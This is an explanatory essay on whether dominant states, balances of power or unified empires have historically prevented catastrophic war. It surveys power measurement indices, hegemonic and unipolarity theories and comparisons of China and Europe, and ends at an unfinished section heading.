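# Whether concentrated or dispersed power has historically prevented catastrophic war

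## What would it mean for the distribution of power to prevent catastrophic war?

Political thinkers have argued for centuries over which distribution of power prevents large wars. Some expect peace when one state or ruler is so much stronger than the rest that nobody dares to fight. Others expect it when several states are strong enough to stop any one of them from conquering the others. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, traces the idea of a balance of power to ancient Greece but says it became a basic concept of international relations in the sixteenth century. It replaced the ideal of peace through empire, which Europeans had inherited from Rome. Sovereign states, equal in right and dignity, would no longer accept that ideal. People who argue over who should control advanced artificial intelligence now appeal to both traditions.

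History can help settle the argument only if it's clear whose power is at issue, how to measure it, and what would count as preventing a war. These questions are harder to answer than they seem.

### Among states, inside a state, over a weapon

Power can be concentrated in three ways. Among states, concentration depends on how much stronger the leading state is than its rivals. Inside a state or empire, it depends on whether one ruler can order a war alone or whether parliaments, generals, courts or provinces can refuse. Sometimes a single weapon is so effective that any government that has it can expect to win, and then concentration depends on how many governments have it.

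Power can be concentrated in one of these places and dispersed in another at the same time. In the summer of 1940, Germany had just overrun France, but Britain, the Soviet Union and Italy still had their own armed forces and policies, so several states shared power in Europe. Within Germany and the Soviet Union, though, one man could decide on war, while in Britain a revolt in the House of Commons had just brought down a prime minister. All of these states had tanks and bombers, and none had a decisive weapon that the others lacked. Five years later, only the United States had the atomic bomb, but its president still depended on Congress for money and on voters for his job.

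So "dispersed power failed in 1940" and "concentrated power failed in 1940" are both defensible sentences. They are about different things.

Conquest also turns wars between neighbouring states into rebellions or civil wars within an empire. If we count only wars between states, a world empire would abolish war by definition, however many of its subjects died fighting. It is therefore more useful to define a catastrophic war as one that kills millions or a large share of the population involved, whether between states or inside one.

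### The basic terms, and the two arguments

A great power is a state able to fight, though not necessarily win, a major war against any other state of its time. A general war draws in most of the great powers and decides their ranking, as the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars did. Polarity is the number of leading powers in a system. A system with one is unipolar, a system with two is bipolar, and a system with three or more is multipolar.

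Preponderance means that one state or coalition has a marked lead in power over its rivals. Its opposite is parity. A hegemon is a preponderant state that also sets and enforces rules for the others. A state that is far stronger than its neighbours but ignores their quarrels is preponderant without being a hegemon. A balance of power exists when no state can dominate because others can combine against it. The states don't have to be equally powerful. Even a state with 40 percent of all power can be balanced by the remaining states, unless they are too hostile to each other to join forces.

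Dominance might prevent war because a weak state that expects certain defeat has little reason to resist, and the dominant state can get most of what it wants without fighting. It can also settle disputes between smaller states and punish those that break the rules.

The case for balance starts with the claim that a government thinking about attacking one neighbour must expect to fight a coalition, and that the more threatening it becomes, the more states have reason to join. If every government understands this, conquest will not look worth the risk.

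Both arguments have an obvious weakness. Nobody can stop a dominant state that decides to attack, and a coalition can form too late or drag its members into a quarrel that would otherwise have stayed small. Estimating how often either happens takes evidence as well as logic.

Defenders of each arrangement also call it "stable", often without saying whether they mean durable or peaceful. The political scientist Nuno Monteiro recounts in *Unrest Assured* how the word's meaning shifted. Kenneth Waltz, whose well-known 1964 article was about the stability of a bipolar world, later admitted that he had confused stability with peace. *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth 1999) then included peace in the definition again and argued that American dominance after the Cold War was both durable and peaceful. Monteiro stopped using the word, which seems wise, since an empire can last for centuries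 while fighting on its frontiers, and a short-lived balance of power can be peaceful throughout.

### Measuring how much power a state has

To test these arguments on many cases, researchers need a numerical measure of power. The most widely used data come from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to compile data on wars and states since 1816. Its *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) defines power as a nation's ability to exercise and resist influence. That ability can't be counted directly, so the project counts resources that tend to go with it: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending.

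For each year, their composite index averages a state's shares of the world total for each of six resources. A state with shares of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 7.6 percent scores 0.031, which means it holds about 3.1 percent of the world's material capabilities. The data now run from 1816 to 2022.

The index has weaknesses, many of which its compilers acknowledge. It weights all six resources equally, whether the year is 1820 or 2020. The compilers grant that an island is easier to defend than a landlocked country, but they leave out geography because, they say, location matters only in relation to a particular neighbour. The index also leaves out the quality of governments and military leaders, and it counts a nuclear arsenal only by its cost. The compilers say that they did not set out to build the best predictor of success in war, and that there is growing evidence that capability and success differ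 in important ways.

The data also have gaps and errors. About a sixth of the yearly entries lack a figure for at least one of the six resources, and the compilers average the rest. From 2002 they count people as "urban" only if they live in cities of at least 300,000, up from 100,000. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* page also records a typing error that once gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.11.

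A subtler problem comes from the use of shares. *Measuring national power* (2004) combines mathematical proofs with data on the major powers to show that scores go wrong when the group of states being compared changes. Suppose power consists only of soldiers and steel. State A has 60 soldiers and 40 tons of steel, and state B has 40 soldiers and 60 tons. Each has an average share of 50 percent, so they are equal. If a third state with 100 tons of steel and no soldiers is added, each ton becomes a smaller share of the total. This lowers B's score more because B has more steel, so A's average falls to 40 percent and B's to 35 percent. A now ranks above B even though neither has gained or lost any soldiers or steel.

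The main alternative to the composite index is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. The Relative National Power project at the University of Denver lists the two as the most popular measures of state power. GDP is simpler, but a rich country with no army scores well on it.

### Measuring how unevenly states share it

Once every great power has a share, a researcher still needs one number to describe the whole distribution. In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), Ray and Singer found that the standard measures work poorly when the number of states is small and changing. This was a practical problem for them because the number of major powers on their list varied from five to eight between 1816 and 1965.

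Economists measure the concentration of a market by adding up the squares of the firms' shares. By this measure, five equal powers score 0.20 and three equal powers score 0.33, although power is perfectly equal in both cases. The Gini index, often used to study income, has a similar problem when one state holds all the power. The score is then 0.50 in a group of two and 0.67 in a group of three.

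Ray and Singer fixed this by subtracting the lowest possible value of the sum of squares and dividing by the range that remains:

**Concentration = √[(sum of squared shares − 1/N) ÷ (1 − 1/N)]**

N is the number of powers, and shares are fractions of 1. The result is always 0 when all powers have equal shares and 1 when one of them holds everything.

If five powers are equal, each has a share of 0.2. Each share squared is 0.04, so the five squares add up to 0.20. Subtracting 1/5 leaves zero, so the index is 0.

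If one power holds 60 percent and the other four hold 10 percent each, the squared shares add up to 0.36 plus four times 0.01, or 0.40. Subtracting 0.20 leaves 0.20, dividing by 0.80 gives 0.25, and the square root is 0.5. Ray and Singer read such scores as fractions of the possible maximum, so this system is half as concentrated as it could be.

Some researchers prefer this index to polarity. The documentation of IFs, a forecasting model from the University of Denver, treats it as an alternative to classifying systems as bipolar or multipolar, which is often less systematic. But the index can give very different systems the same score. If two rivals hold about 44.5 percent each and three minor powers hold under 4 percent each, the index is again 0.5, although the earlier example had a single dominant state. On most theories of war, that is a major difference. The score also doesn't show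 whether the weaker states would combine against the strongest, which a balance of power depends on.

The index also depends on which states are counted as members. Adding three states with no measurable power to the group with one 60 percent member raises the index from 0.50 to 0.56. Ray and Singer intended this, because a smaller fraction of the members then holds the same power. But it also means a dispute over which states count as great powers can change the result.

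### How often wars occur, and how deadly they are

"Preventing war" can mean having fewer wars or having fewer deaths, and the two can come apart badly.

In a hypothetical century with 100 wars, 90 kill 10,000 people each, nine kill 200,000 each, and one kills 20 million. That last war is 1 percent of the wars and 88 percent of the deaths. Real wars are lopsided in much the same way, because a war's death toll depends on how many people fight, how long they fight and how lethal each month of fighting is, and these factors multiply. Doubling all three raises the toll eightfold. They also tend to rise together. When great powers fight each other, they have large populations to draft, factories to replace what they lose and allies who join in, and neither side can defeat the other quickly.

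Suppose some distribution of power prevented half of the 99 smaller wars but led to two giant wars in the century instead of one. A researcher who counted wars would call it a great success, even though the number of dead would nearly double. Someone who worries about catastrophe should care mostly about the rare giant wars, which also provide the fewest examples to learn from.

Which war was the deadliest depends on the measure. The First World War killed some nine or ten million soldiers, far more than any war of the nineteenth century. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, may well have killed more people in total. The usual estimates run from 20 to 30 million dead, most of them civilians who died of famine and disease. The War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870), in which Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, killed far fewer people than either but more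 per head of population. By some estimates, Paraguay lost more than half of its population.

Battle deaths are usually the easiest to document and show how intense the fighting was. Total deaths come closest to what people mean by a catastrophe. Deaths per head show how dangerous a war was for a person caught up in it, though the rate depends on whether one divides by the population of the countries at war or of the whole world. The same death toll is also a smaller share of a world population of eight billion than of two billion.

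### The wars that did not happen

A serious problem would remain even if everything were measured perfectly, because a prevented war leaves no record. Forty years of peace under a dominant state might mean that its dominance stopped three wars, or that nobody wanted to fight in the first place. To credit the distribution of power with the peace, one has to say what would have happened under a different distribution, which nobody can observe.

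Chance also makes a long peace hard to interpret. If the risk of a general war is 2 percent a year, the odds of getting through fifty years without one are about 36 percent. If the risk is 1 percent, they are about 61 percent. Fifty years of peace is therefore only weak evidence that the annual risk was 1 percent rather than 2 percent.

*War Is in the Error Term* argues that some of this uncertainty can never go away. The title refers to the statistical term for whatever an explanation leaves unexplained. On one influential view, states fight because they are uncertain about each other. If both sides knew how a war would end, they could agree on roughly that outcome and avoid the fighting. Governments therefore look for every clue to an opponent's strength and resolve, and adjust their demands to what they find. War then results from what they couldn't see, which a scholar with figures on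 steel and population is unlikely to see either. If that's right, the distribution of power can at most shift the odds of war, and one outbreak or one long peace can't prove or disprove a theory. The argument covers only wars that start from uncertainty, which may not be all of them.

Finally, war changes who holds power, though part of the change comes from how power is measured. According to the coding notes in Our World in Data's *National Material Capabilities*, the number of soldiers is very sensitive to whether a state is at war, so a state's measured power can jump because of the war a researcher wants to explain. Using figures from a few years earlier removes the wartime call-up, but not the arming that governments do because they expect a war.

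The larger difficulty is that general wars change the whole distribution of power. The Second World War ruined Germany and Japan and left the United States and the Soviet Union far stronger than everyone else. No general war followed in the next few decades. The new distribution of power might explain that, but so might exhaustion, the terms of the peace, or the atomic bomb, which was first used in the year the war ended.

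## Has a single dominant state kept the peace among the others?

Some scholars think long periods of peace begin when a general war leaves one state far stronger than the rest. The winner writes rules that suit it, and for a few decades no other state is strong enough to overturn them by force.

Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist, set out a classic version of the argument that a dominant state keeps the peace in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He thought such a state governs the others somewhat as a government governs its citizens, but without legal authority. It often doesn't have to fight to enforce its rules because it has prestige, his term for a reputation for power. If both sides in a dispute know who would win, the weaker one gives way without a war. The order holds as long as no state expects its gains from overthrowing it to exceed its losses. Gilpin expected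 any such order to end eventually, probably in another great war.

*The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, a survey of these theories, describes George Modelski's similar claim that since about 1500 one state at a time has kept order in world politics. In his account, after a generation of what he called global war, each state led for roughly a century (Britain for two).

| Global war | Leading power afterwards |
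|---|---|
| 1494–1517 | Portugal |
| 1579–1609 | Netherlands |
| 1688–1713 | Britain |
| 1792–1815 | Britain again |
| 1914–1945 | United States |

The leading states in Modelski's account owed their position more to shipping and trade than to armies. In each global war, a coalition formed to contain a challenger and broke up after winning. One of the former partners then usually became the next challenger.

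Modelski's theory has a serious flaw as an argument for peace, because the wars that produced the leaders took up about 130 of the 450 years from 1494 to 1945, and the years in between weren't peaceful either. The Thirty Years' War began in 1618, nine years after Modelski's Dutch order was in place, and killed several million people in central Europe. All of Europe's great powers, including Britain, fought in the Seven Years' War during Britain's first century as leader. Modelski himself hoped that the world could learn to choose its leader by something like an election.

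The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needs a country that will set standards and carry more than its share of the costs. Britain did this until 1913 and the United States did it after 1945. Between the wars, Britain was no longer able to and the United States was unwilling, which he thought made the Depression much worse. This argument doesn't by itself show that a dominant country prevents wars, and even the economic theory has critics. Timothy McKeown judged it a poor predictor of when countries would open their markets.

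### Why rivals might stop competing

In 1999, when most of his colleagues expected American dominance to end soon, Wohlforth argued that it could sustain a lasting peace. He reasoned that a government that wants to replace the leading state has to believe it could win a war or a long rivalry against that state. After the Soviet collapse, no government could believe this about the United States, so none was likely to adopt a policy that depended on winning.

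Smaller rivalries should fade too. If Japan trusts the United States to protect it, it has less need to arm against China, and China then has less reason to arm against Japan. If a quarrel breaks out anyway, the dominant state can take a side, and everyone can predict the winner. The Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics* quotes a later version of this argument by Wohlforth, Stephen Brooks and John Ikenberry, who say the United States supplies "reassurance, deterrence, and active management" in the world's key regions.

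Wohlforth later argued that governments care about status as well as safety. When several states are about equally strong, each can think it deserves a higher rank than the others allow. They have less to argue about when one state is much stronger than the rest. But *Unrest Assured* reports that Wohlforth conceded that governments usually seek status together with other goals, which makes a conclusive test difficult and perhaps impossible.

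Most of this works only if the dominant state stays involved. Wohlforth himself thought the main threat to the arrangement was that the United States might withdraw.

### Britain's century

People who credit a dominant state with keeping the peace often point to Britain after 1815. Britain had by far the strongest navy, and London became the centre of world banking and shipping. But the British army was small by continental standards.

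This was often enough in places that ships could reach. By 1840 the ruler of Egypt had taken Syria from the Ottoman Empire, and France sympathized with him. A British-led fleet bombarded the fortress of Acre that year, he gave up Syria, and France chose not to fight. In 1898 French and British expeditions met at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France, whose navy was much weaker, withdrew. Both episodes look a lot like examples of what Gilpin calls prestige.

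Britain had less power to keep the peace in central Europe. In 1863 the British prime minister, Lord Palmerston, warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would not be fighting Denmark alone. Prussia and Austria invaded the next year, and Britain did not intervene, because it had no army that could stop them and no ally willing to provide one. Great powers fought each other in four wars between 1853 and 1871: the Crimean War, a war in Italy, the Austro-Prussian War and the Franco-Prussian War. Britain fought in the Crimean War and couldn't prevent the other three.

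So it's hard to credit Britain with the long quiet periods on the continent. The settlement that the victors of the Napoleonic Wars made in 1815 explains the earlier one at least as well. O'Brien, in *The Myth of Anglophone Succession*, argues that no state since Rome, Britain included, has dominated others on the American scale. If he's right, Britain is a poor precedent for American dominance.

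Monteiro doesn't treat Britain as a dominant state and classifies the whole period from 1816 to 1945 as multipolar. Decades that Modelski uses as evidence about world leadership therefore count in Monteiro's work as evidence about multipolarity.

The claim that British leadership kept the peace in the nineteenth century also applies only to Europe. British leadership did not prevent the Taiping Rebellion in China or the War of the Triple Alliance in South America, both fought in the middle of the century.

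### American dominance after 1991

The United States fits the theory much better. According to *Unrest Assured*, in 2011 its military was about ten times as powerful as any other, the country accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending, and its ocean-going navy was stronger than all others combined.

No two great powers have fought each other since the Cold War ended. This is partly a matter of definition, because there can't be a war between two great powers if only one exists. Wohlforth put it as "2 – 1 = 1". The lack of war between the United States and Russia or China is more informative, but all three had nuclear weapons and had also avoided fighting each other directly in the last decades of the Cold War. In *Unipolarity, status competition, and great power war* (2012), Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth acknowledge that many scholars doubt that unipolarity caused the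 calm among the major powers.

The period is also too short to rule out luck.

Meanwhile the United States itself was at war for 13 of the first 22 years. Monteiro counts four wars between states in that period, and the country fought in all of them: over Kuwait in 1991, over Kosovo in 1999, in Afghanistan from 2001 and in Iraq from 2003. Those 22 years were less than a tenth of American history but included more than a quarter of the country's years at war.

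### How a dominant state gets into wars

Monteiro thinks this was no accident. When there are several great powers, a weak state that falls out with one of them can look to another for protection, though this can turn a small dispute into a confrontation between great powers. When there is only one great power, a weak state that falls out with it has no other protector. After the 1991 war, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained, "We don't have a patron anymore."

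Most states go along with the dominant power. Some don't, often because it is allied with a neighbour they fear, or because they are so unhappy with the status quo that they will take large risks to change it. Monteiro calls these states recalcitrant minor powers. They can't rely on anyone else, so they have a strong motive to get nuclear weapons, which would let them deter even the United States. The United States has a strong motive to stop them before they succeed.

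What happens next depends on which of three strategies the dominant state adopts.

**Defensive dominance** means that the dominant state tries to keep borders, alliances and the distribution of power as they are. War can still start in two ways. A recalcitrant state may arm because it can't be sure the dominant state will stay content with the status quo, and the dominant state may attack before the other finishes arming. A recalcitrant state may also try a small change to the status quo, hoping that nobody will object. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 expecting the United States to accept it. Serbia's leaders made a similar mistake about Kosovo, hoping for help from Russia, which eventually pressed them to accept NATO's terms.

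**Offensive dominance** means changing the status quo in the dominant state's favour by taking territory, replacing governments or weakening rivals. Monteiro's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Recalcitrant states can't accept demands that threaten their survival, and each such war leads the rest to arm faster. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that they already had nuclear weapons.

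**Disengagement** means leaving other regions to themselves. The dominant state can then stay out of wars, but only if it withdraws completely from every region, ending its alliances and bringing its troops home. Otherwise weak states will still fear it and arm. Disengagement also leaves regional powers to compete with no one to restrain them, which makes wars among them more likely.

Monteiro concludes that every option produces wars and that a dominant state needs unusual self-restraint. Some later events fit his argument. He wrote in 2011 that the United States would probably use force against Iran's nuclear programme if it had to, and in June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Persuasion's *America’s Long War in the Middle East* describes the Gulf wars of 1991, 2003 and 2026 as repeated attempts by the dominant state to impose its order on the region.

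The argument's weak point is that these patterns may not be specific to a world with one great power. In an exchange of reviews by Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues (2015), Michael Beckley points out that both superpowers often fought weaker states before 1991. Every country that Monteiro worries about began its nuclear programme in those years, and Beckley says no country has started a new one since. Syria, whose suspected reactor Israel bombed in 2007, may be an exception. A sole great power also has less reason to intervene in distant countries, because it has no rival that would gain from a defeat there.

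Beckley's objection is a good one. Monteiro shows convincingly that having a single dominant state doesn't protect weak states from it. He doesn't show that they would be safer with two or more great powers, and he says he isn't trying to.

### When the leader stays out

The United States never disengaged completely after the Cold War, so Monteiro had no case of it to study. South America offers a smaller test from an earlier period.

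Butt (2013), in *Anarchy and Hierarchy in International Relations*, starts from the idea that powerful states often give weaker ones benefits in return for their cooperation. One of these is justice, in that a government with a grievance can ask the powerful state to settle it instead of going to war. If the powerful state stops offering this, quarrels are more likely to escalate.

Butt uses the idea to explain why South America was so prone to war between 1932 and 1941. Bolivia and Paraguay fought over the Chaco, a dry lowland between them, in a war that killed perhaps 100,000 people. Peru fought Colombia in 1932–33 and Ecuador in 1941. In these years the United States was struggling with the Depression and had promised to stop intervening in its neighbours' affairs. After entering the Second World War, it wanted a united hemisphere and helped push Peru and Ecuador into a settlement.

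The timing fits, but the region was under other pressures. The Depression also hurt South American governments. Bolivia had lost its coast and wanted a river route to the sea, and many people believed the Chaco held oil. Washington hadn't entirely withdrawn either, and it chaired a commission of neutral countries that tried to mediate in the Chaco until 1933. Peru and Ecuador fought over their border again in 1995, when American power was near its height.

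Africa in the 1990s is a more troubling example. Monteiro notes that the United States largely disengaged from the continent after it left Somalia in 1994. The Second Congo War began four years later and drew in the armies of at least seven African states. The best-known estimate is 5.4 million deaths by 2007, mostly from disease and hunger, though critics think the true number is much lower. If the higher estimate is right, a catastrophic war began in the first decade of unipolarity, in a region where the dominant state had little interest. Nobody knows whether American involvement would have stopped it.

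The opposite problem appeared in 1999, while the United States was bombing Serbia. In May, India discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed into territory it held at Kargil in Kashmir, and the two nuclear-armed countries fought for weeks. On July 4 President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, and it did. Monteiro uses the case to show that wars break out elsewhere while the dominant state is occupied, although Pakistan had started planning the operation years earlier. The way the war ended supports Wohlforth, because the dominant state took a side and the fighting stopped.

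### Years at war, or deaths in war

Monteiro and Wohlforth disagree most sharply about how to count. Monteiro counts in great-power years, so one year with six great powers counts as six. The first five rows below come from *Unrest Assured*, and the last two are calculated by division.

| | Multipolar (1816–1945) | Bipolar (1946–1989) | Unipolar (1990–2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
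| Great-power years at war | 143 | 14 | 13 |
| Share at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Such wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Such wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Great powers at war in an average year | 1.10 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Whether unipolarity or multipolarity ranks as the most warlike depends on how the same wars are counted. Unipolarity looks far worse than any earlier period by Monteiro's percentages, which are averaged across the great powers. In the nineteenth century most great powers were at peace in most years, which lowers the average, while after 1990 the United States is the only great power to include. If we count wars per calendar year instead, the multipolar period becomes the worst. The bipolar period comes out best on both measures.

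In a published review of Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) maintained that "Unipolarity is peaceful. The Most Peaceful. Ever. Period." But he accepted two of the article's criticisms. His own argument had covered only conflict among the major powers, and it couldn't explain even that without assuming that the United States would choose to stay involved.

He listed other ways to measure war, including the number of wars, the number of people killed, and a person's chance of dying in organized violence. By all of them, he wrote, the years since 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern state system took shape in the seventeenth century. He said Monteiro's figures were just "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Both soon turned from wars between states into fights against insurgents, which accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars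 since 1990. A theory about how states treat each other doesn't obviously explain these fights.

Wohlforth's measure is better for studying catastrophic war, because Monteiro counts a year of bombing Serbia the same as a year of the First World War for each great power that took part. Monteiro's count of years at war does show how often a country fights, which matters to its soldiers and to the countries it attacks.

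Still, fewer deaths after 1990 don't prove that American dominance saved lives. Monteiro points out that the effect of polarity is difficult to separate from other causes, and that the United States had built a military designed to keep casualties low. Wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine have killed hundreds of thousands of people since Wohlforth wrote, so the record looks less impressive now than it did in 2012.

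### American interventions before and after 1990

Monteiro's sample of four wars is very small. A later study used many more cases to test whether the United States became more willing to use force.

Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*, found a significant increase in American interventions abroad after 1990 compared with the Cold War years (1945–1990). They used the Military Intervention Project, a dataset covering 1776 to 2019 that includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Because one intervention often leads to another, their statistical model accounted for earlier interventions, along with other likely causes, and tested whether the number of interventions shifted when polarity changed.

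Responsible Statecraft (2022), using earlier figures from the same project, reported 392 interventions since 1776, half of them between 1950 and 2019 and more than a quarter since the end of the Cold War. That works out to at least 98 from 1991 to 2019, or about 3.4 a year, and at most 98 from 1950 to 1990, or about 2.4 a year. By this rough calculation, which doesn't adjust for other factors, the annual rate rose by at least 40 percent or so.

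The result supports Monteiro on the narrower question of how the dominant state behaves. Hägerdal and colleagues caution that it may not apply to the world as a whole. The finding also rests on one country and a single change from two superpowers to one. The attacks of September 11, 2001 came after that change, and a statistical model can't show what would have happened without them. Threats and invasions both count as interventions, so an increase in interventions doesn't necessarily mean an increase in deaths.

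### Is the world still unipolar?

Whether the United States is still dominant determines which recent wars count as evidence about dominance. In 2025 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the unipolar period an anomaly, a remark discussed in *America Can't Escape the Multipolar Order* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). Gvalia and Lebanidze reply in *The Unipolar Delusion* (2026) that Washington still acts as though nobody could challenge it.

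Scholars also disagree about whether the United States is still the single dominant power. Brooks and Wohlforth maintain that it remains well above China and much further above every other country. Their critics, in a response on the Cato Institute website, grant that it is the strongest country but call unipolarity "an artifact of the past". *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in *Foreign Affairs*, includes the argument that China can influence major decisions without the best technology, as long as it has enough adequate technology. Peter Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* (2025) already describes a world with two leading powers.

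Whether there is still a single dominant state depends largely on how a pole is defined. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition* treats a pole as a state that can use military force around the world, and by that standard the United States is still the only one. If a pole is a state strong enough to resist the United States in its own region, China has a good claim to be another.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 counts against Wohlforth's argument only if the world was still unipolar. In that case, a major power knowingly invited the hostility of the United States, which he had thought unlikely. But he had said in 1999 that his argument applied less to a conflict between a second-rank power and a weaker state without close ties to the leading state, and Ukraine had no American promise of defence.

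Monteiro's definition has the same loophole, because under it a system stops being unipolar as soon as a competitor appears. Anyone can then defend the claim that dominance keeps the peace by saying, after each major war, that dominance had just ended. To test the claim fairly, a researcher would have to decide when dominance ended using only measures of power, before looking at the wars.

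## Did unified empires prevent war or move it inside their borders?

A state that dominates its neighbours can leave them independent or conquer them and rule them as provinces. Conquest seems more likely to stop wars between them, because a province has no foreign policy and normally no army of its own. But conquest can turn foreign wars into civil wars, so an empire prevents catastrophic war only if its internal wars kill fewer people than the wars they replace.

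China and Europe make a good comparison because they lie at opposite ends of Eurasia, both supported dense farming populations, and China proper is about the same size as Western Europe. According to *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018), a single government ruled China for 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800, or 56 percent of the time. After Rome fell, no empire held a large part of Europe for more than a few decades, and by 1300 Europe had 114 independent states.

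### Rebellions in China, wars between states in Europe

The most direct evidence comes from *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run* (Dincecco and Wang, 2018), which compares land conflicts in the two regions over eight centuries. The yearly rates below are the paper's totals divided by 800.

| 1000–1799 | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Land conflicts | 856 | 1,468 |
| Conflicts per year | 1.1 | 1.8 |
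| Average number of sovereign states | Nearly 85 | 1.5 |
| Most common kind of conflict | Battles and sieges between states | Rebellions and civil wars (over 65%) |
| Foreign threats | From several directions | Mainly steppe nomads (over 80% of external conflicts) |

Unification seems to have moved war inside China's borders. Less than 35 percent of the Chinese conflicts, or at most about 510, were external. Less than a fifth of those, or roughly 100, involved foreigners other than nomads, which is about one every eight years.

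Around half of the Chinese conflicts were rebellions against the government. Regional elites led more than 20 percent of the conflicts, and another 30 percent were mass revolts. Dincecco and Wang think the empire's size contributed to these rebellions, because the court struggled to monitor officials in distant provinces.

Even when unified, China fought foreign wars about as often as England and France did. Dincecco and Wang cite a count by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, in which early modern China fought foreign wars in 56 percent of years, compared with 53 percent for England and 52 percent for France.

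The European list of conflicts draws on reference works by two military historians, and the Chinese list on a catalogue from a military academy in Nanjing. Dincecco and Wang consider the lists broadly comparable, but a historian compiling European battles and sieges could easily miss the kind of peasant uprisings that Chinese officials recorded. The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn't China Give Birth to Democracy?* also objects that categories from Western history can fit China badly. Whether a claimant to the Chinese throne counted as a rebel or the founder of a dynasty depended on whether he won.

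A bigger problem for studying catastrophic war is that both lists give a small local uprising the same weight as a war that destroyed a dynasty.

### Why China kept reuniting

Ko and colleagues trace the difference between the regions to geography. China's most dangerous enemies came from the grasslands to its north, where nomads bred horses and raised cavalry that could outmanoeuvre Chinese infantry. Nomads who lost a battle could retreat into the steppe, which had no cities for a Chinese army to capture. Holding them off took walls and large armies, and small kingdoms couldn't afford either. A large state could tax the safer south to defend the north.

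Western Europe's invaders came from Scandinavia, Central Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Each threat was smaller, and any single capital would have been far from some of the places that needed troops. Several states could therefore defend different parts of the continent better than a single state could.

Ko and colleagues found that each extra nomadic attack per decade in Chinese history went with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher chance of unification in the long run. China suffered about 2.5 attacks per decade on average, so the total effect would be around 16 to 21 points. Ko and colleagues don't claim that the attacks were the only cause, and they also discuss terrain, culture and institutions.

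They also say that war was probably less common in China than in Europe, but that it was deadlier. Before 1750, the data show five Chinese wars that killed more than five million people each and only two European ones. They warn that all such figures are highly speculative, and that most of the victims died of disease and hunger.

One argument is that a single empire taxes its people less and grows faster in peacetime because it doesn't have to compete with other states. But when it collapses, no neighbouring state is left to keep order in part of the region. In Europe, a ruined kingdom usually had neighbours that were still functioning.

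The steppe could explain both China's unity and its war deaths. Ko and colleagues point out that the worst Chinese wars all had a nomadic element, including the Mongol invasions and the Manchu conquest. A divided China would have had the same neighbours and perhaps weaker defences. So the five-to-two count alone can't show that unity made China's wars deadlier.

### A peaceful neighbourhood, depending on the wars counted

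A unified China was also far stronger than Korea, Vietnam and Japan. *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (Kang, Shaw and Fu, 2016) concludes that relations among these states were unusually peaceful because they all accepted a hierarchy. Weaker rulers acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank, sent him tribute and asked him to recognize their succession, and he mostly left them alone. Vietnam sent 74 tribute missions between 1368 and 1644.

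Their dataset has more than 1,100 entries, according to the summary *Why Early Modern East Asia Was Surprisingly Peaceful*. Kang (2014), in *Why was there no religious war in premodern East Asia?*, describes an earlier version with about 950. That version contains only two wars among the four states in 473 years: the Chinese invasion of Vietnam (1407–1428) and the Japanese invasion of Korea (1592–1598).

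China itself looks much less peaceful in Kang's figures. He lists 331 uses of force between China and outsiders, including 244 against Central Asian peoples and 61 pirate raids. He also lists 488 incidents inside China, although a table in the same article gives 464. With either count, almost 60 percent of the incidents were internal, close to Dincecco and Wang's share for a longer period.

An entry in this data can be anything from a raid to a large battle. The Japanese invasion of Korea accounts for 100 entries in the Korean records, so a single war can add more entries than decades of small clashes. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) added Vietnamese records in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*. They couldn't apply the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths because the annals gave no casualty counts, so they read each description and judged whether it was a war or a border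 skirmish.

Hui (2017), in *East Asia's Uneasy Long Peace in Historical Perspective*, disputes both Kang's count of two wars and his explanation. Kang leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea and the Manchu conquest of China because he doesn't class the Manchus of that time as a Chinese-style state. The conquest was the worst war of the period and one of the deadliest in Chinese history. Kang also omits a Chinese expedition to Vietnam in 1788.

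The 1368 start date also matters, because Chinese dynasties had invaded Korea and Vietnam many times before then. Between 598 and 614 the Sui dynasty attacked the Korean kingdom of Koguryo repeatedly, taking so much grain, labour and livestock from its own subjects that many rebelled, and the dynasty fell soon afterwards. Hui thinks the later peace came from experiences like this. Korea and Vietnam were weaker than China but strong enough to make conquest ruinous, and each dynasty had to learn this again.

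*The Rise and Fall of the Confucian Long Peace* (Gigante, Stone and colleagues, 2025) introduces a later dataset, which runs from 1598, when Japan's invasion of Korea ended, to 1894, when China and Japan went to war. Any region will look more peaceful if the period starts just after one big war and stops at the next.

China's neighbours also weaken the idea that large empires push war inside their borders, because their records show that size alone doesn't determine how often people rebel. Vietnam was far smaller than China, yet about two-thirds of the 279 incidents in its records were internal. Korea had only seven local rebellions in roughly four and a half centuries. Rival courts and lords divided Vietnam for long periods, and the dataset counts their wars as internal, which explains part of the contrast.

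### What it cost to build the empires

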